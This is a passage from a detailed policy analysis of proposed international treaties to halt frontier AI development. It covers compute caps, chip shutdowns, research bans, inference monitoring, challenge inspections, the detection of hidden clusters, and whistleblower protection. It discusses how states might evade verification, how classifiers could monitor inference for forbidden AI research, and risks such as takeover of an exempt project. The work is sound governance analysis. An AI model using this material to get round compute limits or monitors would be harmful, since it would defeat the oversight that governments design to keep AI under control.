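If the Technical Body decides it can't get enough assurance about some chips, Article VII requires the operator to switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The draft doesn't define how much assurance is enough. A strict reading could shut down a large part of the AI industry on the first day, while a lenient one could let chips run under checks that a government could easily fool.

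Scher and Thiergart would reserve shutdowns for emergencies and transitions, because people may depend on the services the chips provide. A shutdown is easy to verify, since inspectors can disconnect the main and backup power and confirm from outside that the building is drawing no electricity. This method works poorly if the building also houses unrelated computers, which is one reason for housing AI chips separately.

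Article VII also mentions built-in switches that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. Baker and colleagues urge caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Such a switch would also tempt hackers, since anyone who gained control of it could shut down another country's data centres.

Scher and colleagues would rely more on automated checks at military and intelligence sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access there. They argue that governments would otherwise be less likely to accept the agreement, and that many of these computers have nothing to do with AI. They admit that other countries may find the arrangement unfair.

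Lighter inspections at military sites weaken the checks where a government could most easily keep a secret. The better methods for interpreting power and network patterns require inspectors to see the code first, which military sites are the least likely to allow. Limits on bandwidth and precision would suit these sites better, because inspectors can check much of the equipment without learning what it computes. An agreement could reasonably require tighter hardware limits from governments that want lighter inspections.

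### Customers, applications and running speed

The customer checks in ControlAI's brief on national regulators could expose a buyer who rented 100 chips from each of 20 companies, while MIRI's inspectors might see only 20 small jobs. But a customer check won't reveal that a respectable company has lied about its work, so the two approaches would complement each other.

A developer can make an existing model more useful without changing its parameters, for example by giving it software tools or having many copies work together. This isn't training, so it doesn't count towards MIRI's training caps. The application licence in ControlAI's brief would cover such a product, but somebody would have to measure whether it added significant ability, and products built on models too small to need a training licence would apparently not be covered.

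Aguirre would let an AI system run at up to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart cite tests in which 16 chips running the Llama model generated about 1,000 tokens a second. At that rate per chip, a system at Aguirre's limit could generate more than 6 million tokens a second, enough for a very large commercial service.

The limit would hardly affect ordinary business. It is a backstop against a single extremely fast system and would do little about many slower ones. A company could run ten systems, each just under the limit, and have them share results, so Aguirre's rule would need to define when such systems count as one.

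### The assumption about existing models

MIRI's draft leaves inference on existing models largely unrestricted because Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, doubted that those models could do much to advance AI research. They wrote only that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't "obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to bring superintelligence substantially closer. Models have improved considerably since then, so a government adopting the draft now couldn't simply rely on that judgement.

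At the speed in the Llama tests, the company with 10,000 H100s could produce 625,000 tokens a second, about as much text as half a million people typing without a break. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. Most of those tokens might be useless for research, but if a model could do even a modest part of a researcher's job well, one commercial data centre could supply an enormous amount of research labour.

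Even if AI writes much of a company's code, research may not speed up by the same amount. If writing code takes 30 per cent of a researcher's time and AI reduces this to nothing, the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast. People still have to choose the experiments, wait for the chips to run them and work out what the results mean. A better test of AI's ability to do AI research would be whether it can complete, with little human help, whole research projects that lead to more efficient training. The independent forecasts that Scher and colleagues cited in 2025 put the automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033, but they predate the latest models and can't show whether the premise holds today.

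If it fails, inspectors won't be looking for everything the draft forbids. The research ban would presumably apply even when an AI does the research, but Article VII is mainly designed to detect training. Scher and colleagues say that verifying that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work is much harder than verifying that nobody is creating a new one.

Scher and Thiergart describe one possible check, in which a small program scans every question and answer and flags forbidden content. They think it could add less than 10 per cent to the cost of running a model. The program could be useful even if it missed most violations, because a serious research effort would need many forbidden questions. If it caught only 1 per cent of violations, it would still have a 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 500 violations.

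False alarms would be a bigger problem. If the program wrongly flagged one question in a thousand, a service that received a billion questions a day would produce a million false alarms daily. Borderline cases would also be hard to classify, since a request to fix a bug in training code could come from a student or from a secret project.

Inference monitoring could not cover every copy of a model. Anyone can keep a copy of a model once its developer has published it, and MIRI's draft lets people own 16 H100s without registering them, which is enough to run the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to monitor all inference is to keep a model inside a few secure data centres from the start. That is no longer possible for models people have already downloaded.

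Waiting makes this worse, because every model trained before the agreement takes effect would remain available. The tests in Article XIII apply only to models created through declared training under the agreement, so the most capable older models, which may have been trained with a hundred times more computation than the cap allows, would be exempt. MIRI could extend the tests to these models and require the first round before the agreement takes effect, while governments can still decide whether to restrict inference as well.

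## Which AI research stays permitted

Better training methods would gradually make any cap on computation less effective, so MIRI's draft also restricts research into such methods. ControlAI, Aguirre and Miotti would leave human researchers mostly free to do this research.

Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, think training methods could still become much more efficient. Today's models need far more data than a person does to learn, which suggests there is room for improvement. The researchers also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the training of large neural networks used in current AI. A successful alternative might need so little computation that a limit on chips would hardly affect it.

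### The four kinds of restricted research

Article VIII of MIRI's draft covers research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the caps
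- advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The last two are on the list partly because efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide. They are also broader than the first because they lack qualifiers like "significantly" or "dramatically". Factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and smartphone chips, so a ban on better fabrication could hold back phones as well. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can easily tell a finished AI chip from a phone chip, which helps with monitoring production but not with research on a process that both chips share.

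The Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body, on which every member state has a representative, would classify restricted research as controlled or banned. States must monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. They must prevent banned research, and may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The list of prohibited activities is long so that it covers projects that cross borders. If a company in one country hires a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third, all three states are responsible. The draft doesn't assign any of the four kinds of restricted research to either class, so a government signing it would not yet know how much research it had agreed to ban.

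Work on specific applications stays permitted if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. The article encourages drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. Its text already restricts approaches other than machine learning, such as AI modelled on the brain, but its commentary only leaves open the possibility of restricting them later.

### Approved methods and carve-outs

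Article IV separately limits training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, MIRI's name for a list that the Technical Body maintains. Unlike research, which is legal unless it falls into a restricted category, a technique is illegal in these larger runs until the Technical Body approves it.

The Technical Body's list affects the narrow research that the draft encourages. Suppose a laboratory invents a new kind of neural network for predicting the weather. Article VIII would permit the research, and the laboratory could test the network in small runs without approval. But it could not use the network in a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP until the Technical Body added it to the list. The draft sets no deadline for that decision.

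The Technical Body may also create carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. Within a carve-out, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could have a presumption of approval, and larger runs could go ahead under supervision. For example, a company might train a driving model under supervision with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the cap. But the article doesn't require the Technical Body to create any carve-outs, so a car company would have no right to one. Either the United States or China could also veto a carve-out.

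The draft doesn't limit the size of training runs inside a carve-out, so their safety would depend on the models staying narrow. A developer's stated purpose is poor evidence of that. A model trained on most of the web isn't narrow even if it is sold only to hospitals, while one trained on medical scans probably is. Inspectors would see the training data and could refuse the web-trained model, but a sensible rule would define a carve-out by data and tested abilities as well as by use.

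### Checking what researchers do

Research is harder to police than large training runs because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's study of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half were developed with less computing power than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Under MIRI's draft, nobody would have to register eight H100s or report a run of that size. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

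Article IX therefore focuses on researchers. Each state would set up an agency that stays in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted areas, explains the rules to them and penalises violations. The agency would also give them a secure way to report accidental restricted discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to do restricted work or who now work close to it, while the researcher's own government watches for misconduct. They could also track where these researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI companies.

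Interviewing researchers looks manageable if the list is short. If one American and one Chinese official together interviewed each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies twice a year, and each official did one interview per working day, the two governments would need about 90 officials in total. They would need about 1,250 to cover the estimated 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. But Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, which is far too many to interview.

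A researcher in a secret project would probably lie in an interview. Scher suggests lie detectors as an extra screen but notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable. Employment records may be harder to fake. If twenty specialists in training methods left their jobs in the same year and none could name a new employer, other governments would have good reason to investigate. Governments could also use these records to find specialists who need jobs. In 1994, the International Science and Technology Center began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere.

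Scher lists 28 possible ways of checking or supporting a research ban. For organisations that have declared themselves, he favours automated methods, such as an AI that reads all their code and reports only suspected violations. This would expose fewer secrets than a human auditor. However, an organisation might withhold some of its code or write it to deceive the AI. Employees could also regularly sign statements that no banned work is under way, which takes little effort but would not stop a competent cheat.

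The most useful check may come when somebody tries to use a new method. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of some important innovations depends on the size of the run. A secret project might therefore want time on a big cluster, where inspectors would compare its code with the approved list. Scher acknowledges that this check can't catch a group with its own large, hidden data centre.

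Legal penalties could reduce AI research substantially even if few violations were detected. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a 90 per cent reduction would increase the time it takes for MIRI's cap to become ten times looser from about two years to 21. Progress might fall by less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

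That estimate also becomes less useful if AI does the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but very few experts, so interviews and employment records would provide much less evidence of it. One of his suggestions is to keep new models bad at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of their training data. This would not affect capable models that people already have.

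### Plans that restrict systems instead

ControlAI's prohibitions apply to what an AI can do or is doing, regardless of how it was made. Under its ban on AI systems developing other AI systems, a person could still legally invent a new training method, but an AI could not. This rule interferes much less with human scientists, and it targets the research that could speed up most suddenly. However, it would not stop the steady human progress that worries MIRI, and inspectors would have to determine how much of an idea came from the researcher and how much from the software.

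Aguirre would use liability to steer research. Developers of the systems he considers most dangerous would have to pay for any harm they caused, even if they had taken reasonable care. Safe harbours would protect developers of limited and controllable systems from this rule. A company could still study more dangerous designs, but selling a specialised tool would be less financially risky. That is a weak deterrent for a company that expects superintelligence to make it enormously rich. Aguirre would also allow people to combine several tools into larger systems under human oversight, so someone would have to check whether the combination still qualified for the safe harbour.

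Miotti's treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that makes AI more capable or cheaper to develop, but none of its main obligations restricts such work. The treaty instead relies on lowering its thresholds.

The international agency that would decide when to lift the treaty's ban is also meant to research how to control highly powerful AI. The treaty doesn't explain how the agency could do this when the ban on systems above the cap makes no exception for it. A separate proposal from October 2023, by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis, fills this gap with a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would develop advanced AI for its member states while a moratorium applied to everyone else. The treaty would need an added exemption to allow for MAGIC.

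### Three projects under four plans

The plans treat a protein model, a paper on training methods and a safety experiment quite differently. In the table's examples, the paper comes from a university and the safety experiment involves adjusting a frontier model trained before the agreement.

| Plan | Protein model, 10²³ FLOP | Paper on a more efficient optimiser | Safety team fine-tuning an old model |
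|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, for MIRI | Needs approval and listed methods | Could be free, controlled or banned | Free up to 10²² FLOP, banned above 10²³ unless exempt |
| Miotti | National safeguards | Free | Banned if the model took over 10²⁴ FLOP |
| ControlAI | No training licence, but needs a safety case | Free if people did the research | Licence if the model becomes more capable |
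| Aguirre | No duty before training | Free | Depends on the model's total training and abilities |

Under MIRI's draft, the protein model would count as application-specific work, and a medical carve-out could give it a presumption of approval. But even a narrow model that designs useful proteins might also help design dangerous ones, and Scher and colleagues list novel biological weapons among the possible misuses of AI. Their carve-out is suited to preventing superintelligence, so a government would need separate rules for biological risks.

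The optimiser paper is the hardest case. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of data. If a new one cuts training computation by 10 per cent, few people would call that dramatic, so Article VIII seems to permit the paper. But ten such improvements, if they all worked together, would cut computation by about 65 per cent, nearly the threefold yearly gain that MIRI wants to stop. The commentary would ban all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which clearly includes this paper. Even if the author could publish it, nobody could use the optimiser above 10²² FLOP until the Technical Body approved it.

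Most safety fine-tuning would fall well within MIRI's limits. By the usual approximation for language models, a team could train the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on about 4 billion tokens without reporting it, and on about 41 billion before reaching the post-training cap. It is less clear whether larger experiments would be allowed. The exceptions mention safety evaluations, which might not include training a model to be safer, and the provision for larger runs refers to the main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but not to the post-training cap. An explicit exemption for safety training would resolve this uncertainty.

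### Free inquiry

Scher and colleagues argue that their research ban is necessary, and hope it can be narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI. Their main precedent is American nuclear law, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb but later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled.

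AI methods are also far more widely known than bomb designs were in 1946, when the law took effect. A ban could slow the spread of new ideas, but it would have to cover a subject that universities teach and companies use every day. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, another of MIRI's precedents, scientists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Article VIII would be broader, restricting one of the main aims of a whole field.

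Scher warns that governments could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He and his colleagues at MIRI argue that the current race carries a greater danger of authoritarian rule, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument supports a halt, but it doesn't justify every power to watch researchers. Article IX lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews, which offers little protection if that government is abusing its powers. Researchers may ask the Research Controls division for a ruling, but the draft names no independent body to hear appeals. The draft should include one, particularly for bans on publishing and teaching.

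### Unclear borders

A researcher could break Article VIII unintentionally, because nobody can know how useful a method is before testing it. MIRI proposes that the Research Controls division interpret the rules case by case, as a US nuclear agency does for weapons secrets. Scher adds that researchers could register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. Registration would protect an honest researcher from punishment for a surprising result, but he concedes that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

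A numerical threshold might help, such as a ban on any method that reduces the computation needed for a standard task by more than 20 per cent. Smaller gains would still add up, however, and a method might save 5 per cent in a small test and 50 per cent in a large one. Better training data can improve a model just as a better algorithm can, but a rule on data would have to distinguish improvement from ordinary cleaning and selection.

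The approved-methods list is much clearer, since a technique is either on it or not. If nearly all large clusters are supervised, the list might be enough, and scientists could keep publishing. But a government that fears a rival has hidden clusters will want to stop publication too, because the rival could use any published method. The case for restricting publication therefore depends heavily on how many chips remain hidden. An agreement could begin with the list and add a publication ban only if the search for chips went badly.

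### Safety research during a halt

MIRI wants the halt to give safety researchers time, but its rules would also limit what they can study. Scher and colleagues expect the harder problems of controlling AI to appear only in more advanced systems. Under their cap, researchers could spend decades on older models that never show those problems. Restricting research on distributed training would also make it harder to know whether the agreement can still detect such training. The Technical Body could classify that research as controlled instead of banning it.

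MIRI accepts the loss because it thinks building the advanced systems is itself the danger. It also rejects the hope that early human-level AI could quickly solve the problem, since such systems might be neither controllable nor good enough at the work. This position is consistent, but researchers would have to become confident about superintelligence largely from theory and weaker models.

An exempt body like MAGIC would let some researchers test their ideas on stronger systems. But it would also hold systems that everyone else had agreed not to build, so a theft, an accident or a takeover by one government could defeat the purpose of the halt. MIRI leaves such a project for later and lists a globally monitored one among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Waiting is safer if researchers can learn most of what they need from existing models. If they can't, the halt could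 last indefinitely, because gathering the evidence needed to end it would require experiments that the agreement forbids.

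## Inspections and the search for undeclared clusters

Inspectors stationed at registered data centres can't see unregistered clusters, so Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues combines national intelligence, reports from insiders, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Either the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory, which is a serious gap. Intelligence can partly make up for this, but the published evidence suggests that outsiders reliably find only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more. A hidden cluster of about 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's training cap in 12 days.

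### How a challenge inspection would work

Any member state may request a challenge inspection based on credible information about dangerous AI activities. The Executive Council can also act on analysis from the Technical Body's intelligence division. The Council may ask for more information, approve an inspection or drop the matter. Once it approves an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, other governments may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles that leave it.

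The owner of a large site could not secretly empty it in a day. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, all of which would have to pass the officials outside. The owner could still erase the code and records, so inspectors might never learn what the cluster had been used for. That loss would matter less under MIRI's rules, because keeping more than 16 H100s outside a declared site is already a violation. Secret research would be harder to prove through an inspection because it may leave behind only files.

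The 24 hours start when the Council decides, and the draft sets no deadline for the decision. If a government first raises its concern through the dispute procedure, the suspected state has five days to explain itself, which gives it five days' warning. The Chemical Weapons Convention, MIRI's model here, allows ten days for an explanation. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run at MIRI's cap in 28 hours, so inspectors would often arrive after the run had ended. They could prevent the next run, but copies of the model might already be elsewhere.

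Article X requires both the state that requested the inspection and the state being inspected to approve the inspection team. The Technical Body keeps lists of approved inspectors, which should avoid most arguments over names, but the article has no rule for a state that rejects everyone proposed. A default team, chosen in advance from the lists, would prevent a state from blocking an inspection this way.

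A country must accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council agrees on a different number. Twenty is probably enough to follow up good leads on large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. The estimate is probably too low, but operators would have declared most of these sites anyway. The quota is far too small to search ordinary buildings. If one hidden cluster were among 100 equally suspicious buildings, a year's 20 inspections would have a one-in-five chance of finding it.

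### Who can block an inspection

Each challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so both the United States and China must agree. The draft doesn't require a member to recuse itself when the suspected site is on its own territory. Read literally, it lets either government block every inspection of itself and its allies, a power that France and India would not have.

Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a critical function because, without a credible threat of detection, governments may fear that their rivals are cheating. Only the two governments with the most reason to fear each other have a veto.

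No voting rule can get foreign inspectors into an American or Chinese military base if the government there refuses, but the rule determines whether that refusal violates the agreement. If the Council can approve an inspection without the suspected state's vote, a state that then keeps the inspectors out has openly broken the agreement. A state with a veto has the right to block the inspection, so other governments may draw their own conclusions but can't point to a violation.

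*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's earlier text for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. Its fifteen-member council, which includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, can approve a challenge inspection by majority, so no government could block one alone. But the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, since other countries could vote to send inspectors to their most sensitive sites.

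A compromise would keep the two-member Council but take away a member's vote on inspections of its own territory. Each government could then inspect the other whenever it had credible information. The limit of 20 inspections a year would restrain harassment, and a government that made frivolous requests could expect the other to do the same.

MIRI's draft also sets a stricter condition for requesting inspections than the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which it is modeled. In the passage that Scher and colleagues quote, the Convention gives each member the right to request an inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory to resolve questions about possible non-compliance. MIRI's draft requires credible information about dangerous AI activities. Satellite images of a new high-capacity power line to a guarded building would raise a question about compliance, but they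 may not count as credible information about what happens inside. The Convention's wording suits AI better, because outsiders will usually have evidence of a building and its electricity use long before they have evidence of a training run.

The 2023 draft treaty by Miotti has no inspection procedure yet. Its parties would recognise that independent evaluators need a way to investigate within their borders and promise to negotiate one in good faith. They would also have to investigate credible threats and report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The treaty would therefore give Britain, France and Russia the same protection as the United States and China.

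According to Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, *A Narrow Path* relies on inspectors at known sites, satellite and aerial surveillance, and monitoring of power use. Of the eight proposals they compare, only *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* lack challenge inspections. A national regulator could still search a suspected site under its own country's law, which may be enough for the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, but a foreign government that noticed the same site would have no agreed way to get inside.

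### What governments can learn on their own

The Council's veto doesn't stop governments from gathering intelligence. Under Article X, each member uses its own satellites, aircraft and signals interception to check the others. Members promise not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. A government that conceals a cluster therefore commits a second violation, and other countries may be able to show that it hid something even if they never enter the site.

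The language on interference comes from the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences, but MIRI's definition of the protected intelligence methods also includes cyber operations. Under a literal reading, a government that fixed a security flaw in a data centre's network could be interfering with a rival's verification. The draft protects only intelligence work that is consistent with international law, which may exclude most hacking. It should still state explicitly whether such fixes are allowed, because data centres need good security against thieves as well as rivals.

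The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, using everything the Technical Body receives. Their analysts could compare the other country's register with sales records, satellite images and electricity data, then ask about any discrepancy. They wouldn't need the Council's consent to do this. The comparison works best when the sources are independent of the government under suspicion, but many aren't. A state planning to cheat could falsify its own register and pressure its electricity companies.

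Chip sales give the two governments unequal evidence. NVIDIA is American, so the Chinese government doesn't control its records of sales to China. China would have to check American clusters largely from American companies' records. But NVIDIA's records of sales to China would not include chips from China's own growing industry or smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. Each government would therefore have reason to doubt the other's figures and would want to inspect factories as well as data centres.

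Intelligence gathering matters even more in countries outside the agreement, which have not promised to admit inspectors. MIRI's draft encourages members to look for dangerous AI projects there but doesn't require it. Scher and colleagues expect the danger alone to motivate governments to spy on any country that could build superintelligence.

### Informants

Satellites can't show what happens inside a military base, so an insider may be the only source of evidence. MIRI's draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with their families and close associates. Members may not dismiss or prosecute them, and a confidentiality agreement can't prevent a report. Informants can report to the Technical Body through an anonymous channel. Members must also offer them and their families asylum, with travel documents and help to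 leave safely.

Asylum is probably the most valuable of these protections, because another country provides it. An engineer who exposes a secret government project can't count on that government to obey the rule against retaliation. Miotti's treaty calls for each state to set up "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers but doesn't offer asylum. It requires civilian AI developers to report suspected violations and sets up a hotline between national leaders. Koopmanschap and Barten list no whistleblower protections in *A Narrow Path*.

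Scher and colleagues note that the safeguards for nuclear material also encourage people to come forward but don't protect informants from their own governments. The United States has filled similar gaps with national law. A 1949 act allowed it to admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues also consider rewards for informants, but say a government may see these as paying its citizens to defect.

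Large projects are much more likely than small ones to be exposed by an informant. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a project in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 95 per cent with 300 insiders and under 10 per cent with ten. Real insiders influence one another, and a government would choose discreet people, so these figures are only illustrative. But a cluster of 24 chips might need only a handful of staff, so an agreement can't rely on one of them reporting it.

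### How small a cluster outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into three groups: those for keeping monitored clusters within the rules, those for bringing new chips under monitoring, and those for finding existing undeclared clusters. They find that the proposals focus on the first group. The Compute Pause Button and *Keep the Future Human* have no measures in the third group, though the Pause Button includes challenge inspections.

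The search for undeclared clusters is also the task they expect to fail first as violations require less computing. Inspectors who know where a chip is can monitor it whether its cluster has 10,000 chips or 100. But a search depends on visible signs, and small clusters have fewer.

The table shows how quickly those signs disappear. It scales the power figures from 10 MW for 10,000 chips, and the training times use MIRI's assumption about chip performance.

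| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders might notice | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site and power lines | 3 hours | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | 320 years |
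| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | 2,000 years |

Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre in satellite images. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or similarly large machinery. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as many hotels and supermarkets, and one of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

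Electricity use is also less informative for smaller clusters. Data centres draw nearly constant power, while most businesses use less at night. Few customers draw a steady 10 MW, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories do, and inspectors could visit those whose use looks suspicious. But a 100 kW load is similar to that of millions of ordinary businesses. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation to see its records, and aircraft need permission to fly over the country. Satellites need neither, which makes them the most useful method against an uncooperative government.

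The figure of 10,000 chips rests mainly on one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier for recognising data centres. It found every facility in his sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample therefore seems to have contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. If it were near the bottom, satellites could find clusters of 3,000 or 4,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 chips, but they give no test results.

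A test of how many data centres a method finds doesn't show how many other buildings it flags by mistake. Even a method that wrongly flagged only one building in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms in a search of a million buildings. Inspecting them all would use up five years of a country's challenge inspections.

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government making a serious effort might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. They have less evidence on this than on ordinary detection, and say the uncertainty is large. A satellite search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that a country has no openly built large data centre outside the register, but weaker evidence that it has no secret one.

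### How many chips are unaccounted for

Another approach is to count the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

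Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify many of the remaining owners, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit isn't very reassuring for MIRI's draft, because a million chips could form a thousand hidden clusters of 1,000, each of which could reach the draft's cap in 12 days if its chips were as fast as H100s.

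Investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's separate survey of very large data centres located only about 15 per cent of the stock of chips, although it did not look for smaller sites. A company known to own a million chips could still keep some of them at an undeclared site. Investigators would have to compare the company's purchases with the chips that inspectors count, including broken ones.

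Once monitors track new chips from the factory, the stock of hidden chips should shrink as older ones wear out. But better training methods could outweigh this loss. If half the chips in a hidden cluster of 1,000 failed within four years while training methods became three times as efficient each year, the remaining 500 could do as much training as about 40,000 could at the start. The hidden stock therefore becomes less dangerous over time only if the research restrictions succeed in slowing these improvements.

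### Whether other methods can find the small clusters

MIRI's registration threshold of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller than the clusters that satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues don't expect satellites to find the smaller clusters, so they would rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians, offers to buy or store chips, undercover purchases and informants.

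These methods look reasonably effective against private owners. A laboratory that bought three servers from a normal supplier appears in the supplier's records, and it has little reason to risk prosecution if the government will pay for the chips or house them cheaply. Some owners will refuse to comply, and some chips will have changed hands without records. But if governments miss a few clusters of 24 chips, they would have time to keep looking, because each cluster would need more than a year to reach the cap.

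The same methods are weaker when the government is hiding chips, because it collects the reports and can exempt its own projects from them. Foreign inspectors would see only samples of the sales data and interview only some of the technicians. Scher and colleagues concede that domestic searches may not give enough assurance if a state deliberately undermines them, so they also want intelligence and challenge inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that countries enforce the rules at home, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other.

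Of the clusters a government might hide, one of about 1,000 H100s may be the most worrying. At MIRI's 2025 price, the chips would cost about $31 million, which is very little for a major power. Satellites would probably miss the cluster, and it could reach the cap in less than two weeks. Supply records and informants are the best hope of finding it, but neither is dependable against a careful government. Even if they produced a lead, a suspected government with a seat on the Council could veto the inspection.

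A higher cap would make this problem much smaller. A cluster just too small for satellites to find would need about three years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP cap in *A Narrow Path*. During that time, a technician might talk or investigators might trace the chips. So the plan can work with weaker inspection rights than MIRI's, as long as models trained below 10²⁷ FLOP are safe. If they aren't, hidden clusters would be just as dangerous under this plan as under MIRI's, and governments would have fewer ways to find them.

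Governments could find undeclared clusters more easily if they started looking before an agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues suggest that they track domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents in advance, exchange some figures voluntarily and use intelligence to estimate each other's computing capacity. A state that later left a known data centre off its register would have to explain where the chips had gone. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they recognise the strategic importance of superintelligence. Public negotiations over a low cap could encourage this secret building, so the record of existing clusters would be most useful if governments made it before the talks began.

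## Who can change the limits and what follows a breach

If a discovery let developers train the same model with a tenth of the compute, every cap in these drafts would immediately become ten times looser in effect. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the Coalition Technical Body could tighten the limits the same day, but either the United States or China could let the change lapse a month later. Enforcement also depends on these two governments. Each can veto a finding against itself, so a serious dispute between them could move quickly from a complaint to unilateral sanctions or force.

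### The supervising bodies

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years and can renew the term once. Both governments must agree to dismiss the Director-General, which gives the office some protection from each of them. The Council also sets policy and the budget, which its members fund. It can invite other countries to join its debates and can add members, though each new member would also have a veto.

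Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That board has 35 members and decides by majority vote, so it can act against the wishes of a major power. ISIA, the agency in MIRI's earlier treaty, is closer to that model. Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty notes that the IAEA had existed for more than a decade when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new duties. AI has no such agency, so states would have to create one. The Technical Body would also be new, and the first registers of chips would be due after only 120 days. Governments should probably hire and train its staff before the agreement takes effect.

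*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, proposes that the national regulators be independent of politicians. The plan's later, international phase includes a joint research project called GUARD. Aguirre expects the United States and China each to conclude that limits serve its own interests. The two countries would then make an agreement, with an international agency modelled on nuclear inspection.

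### How a limit changes

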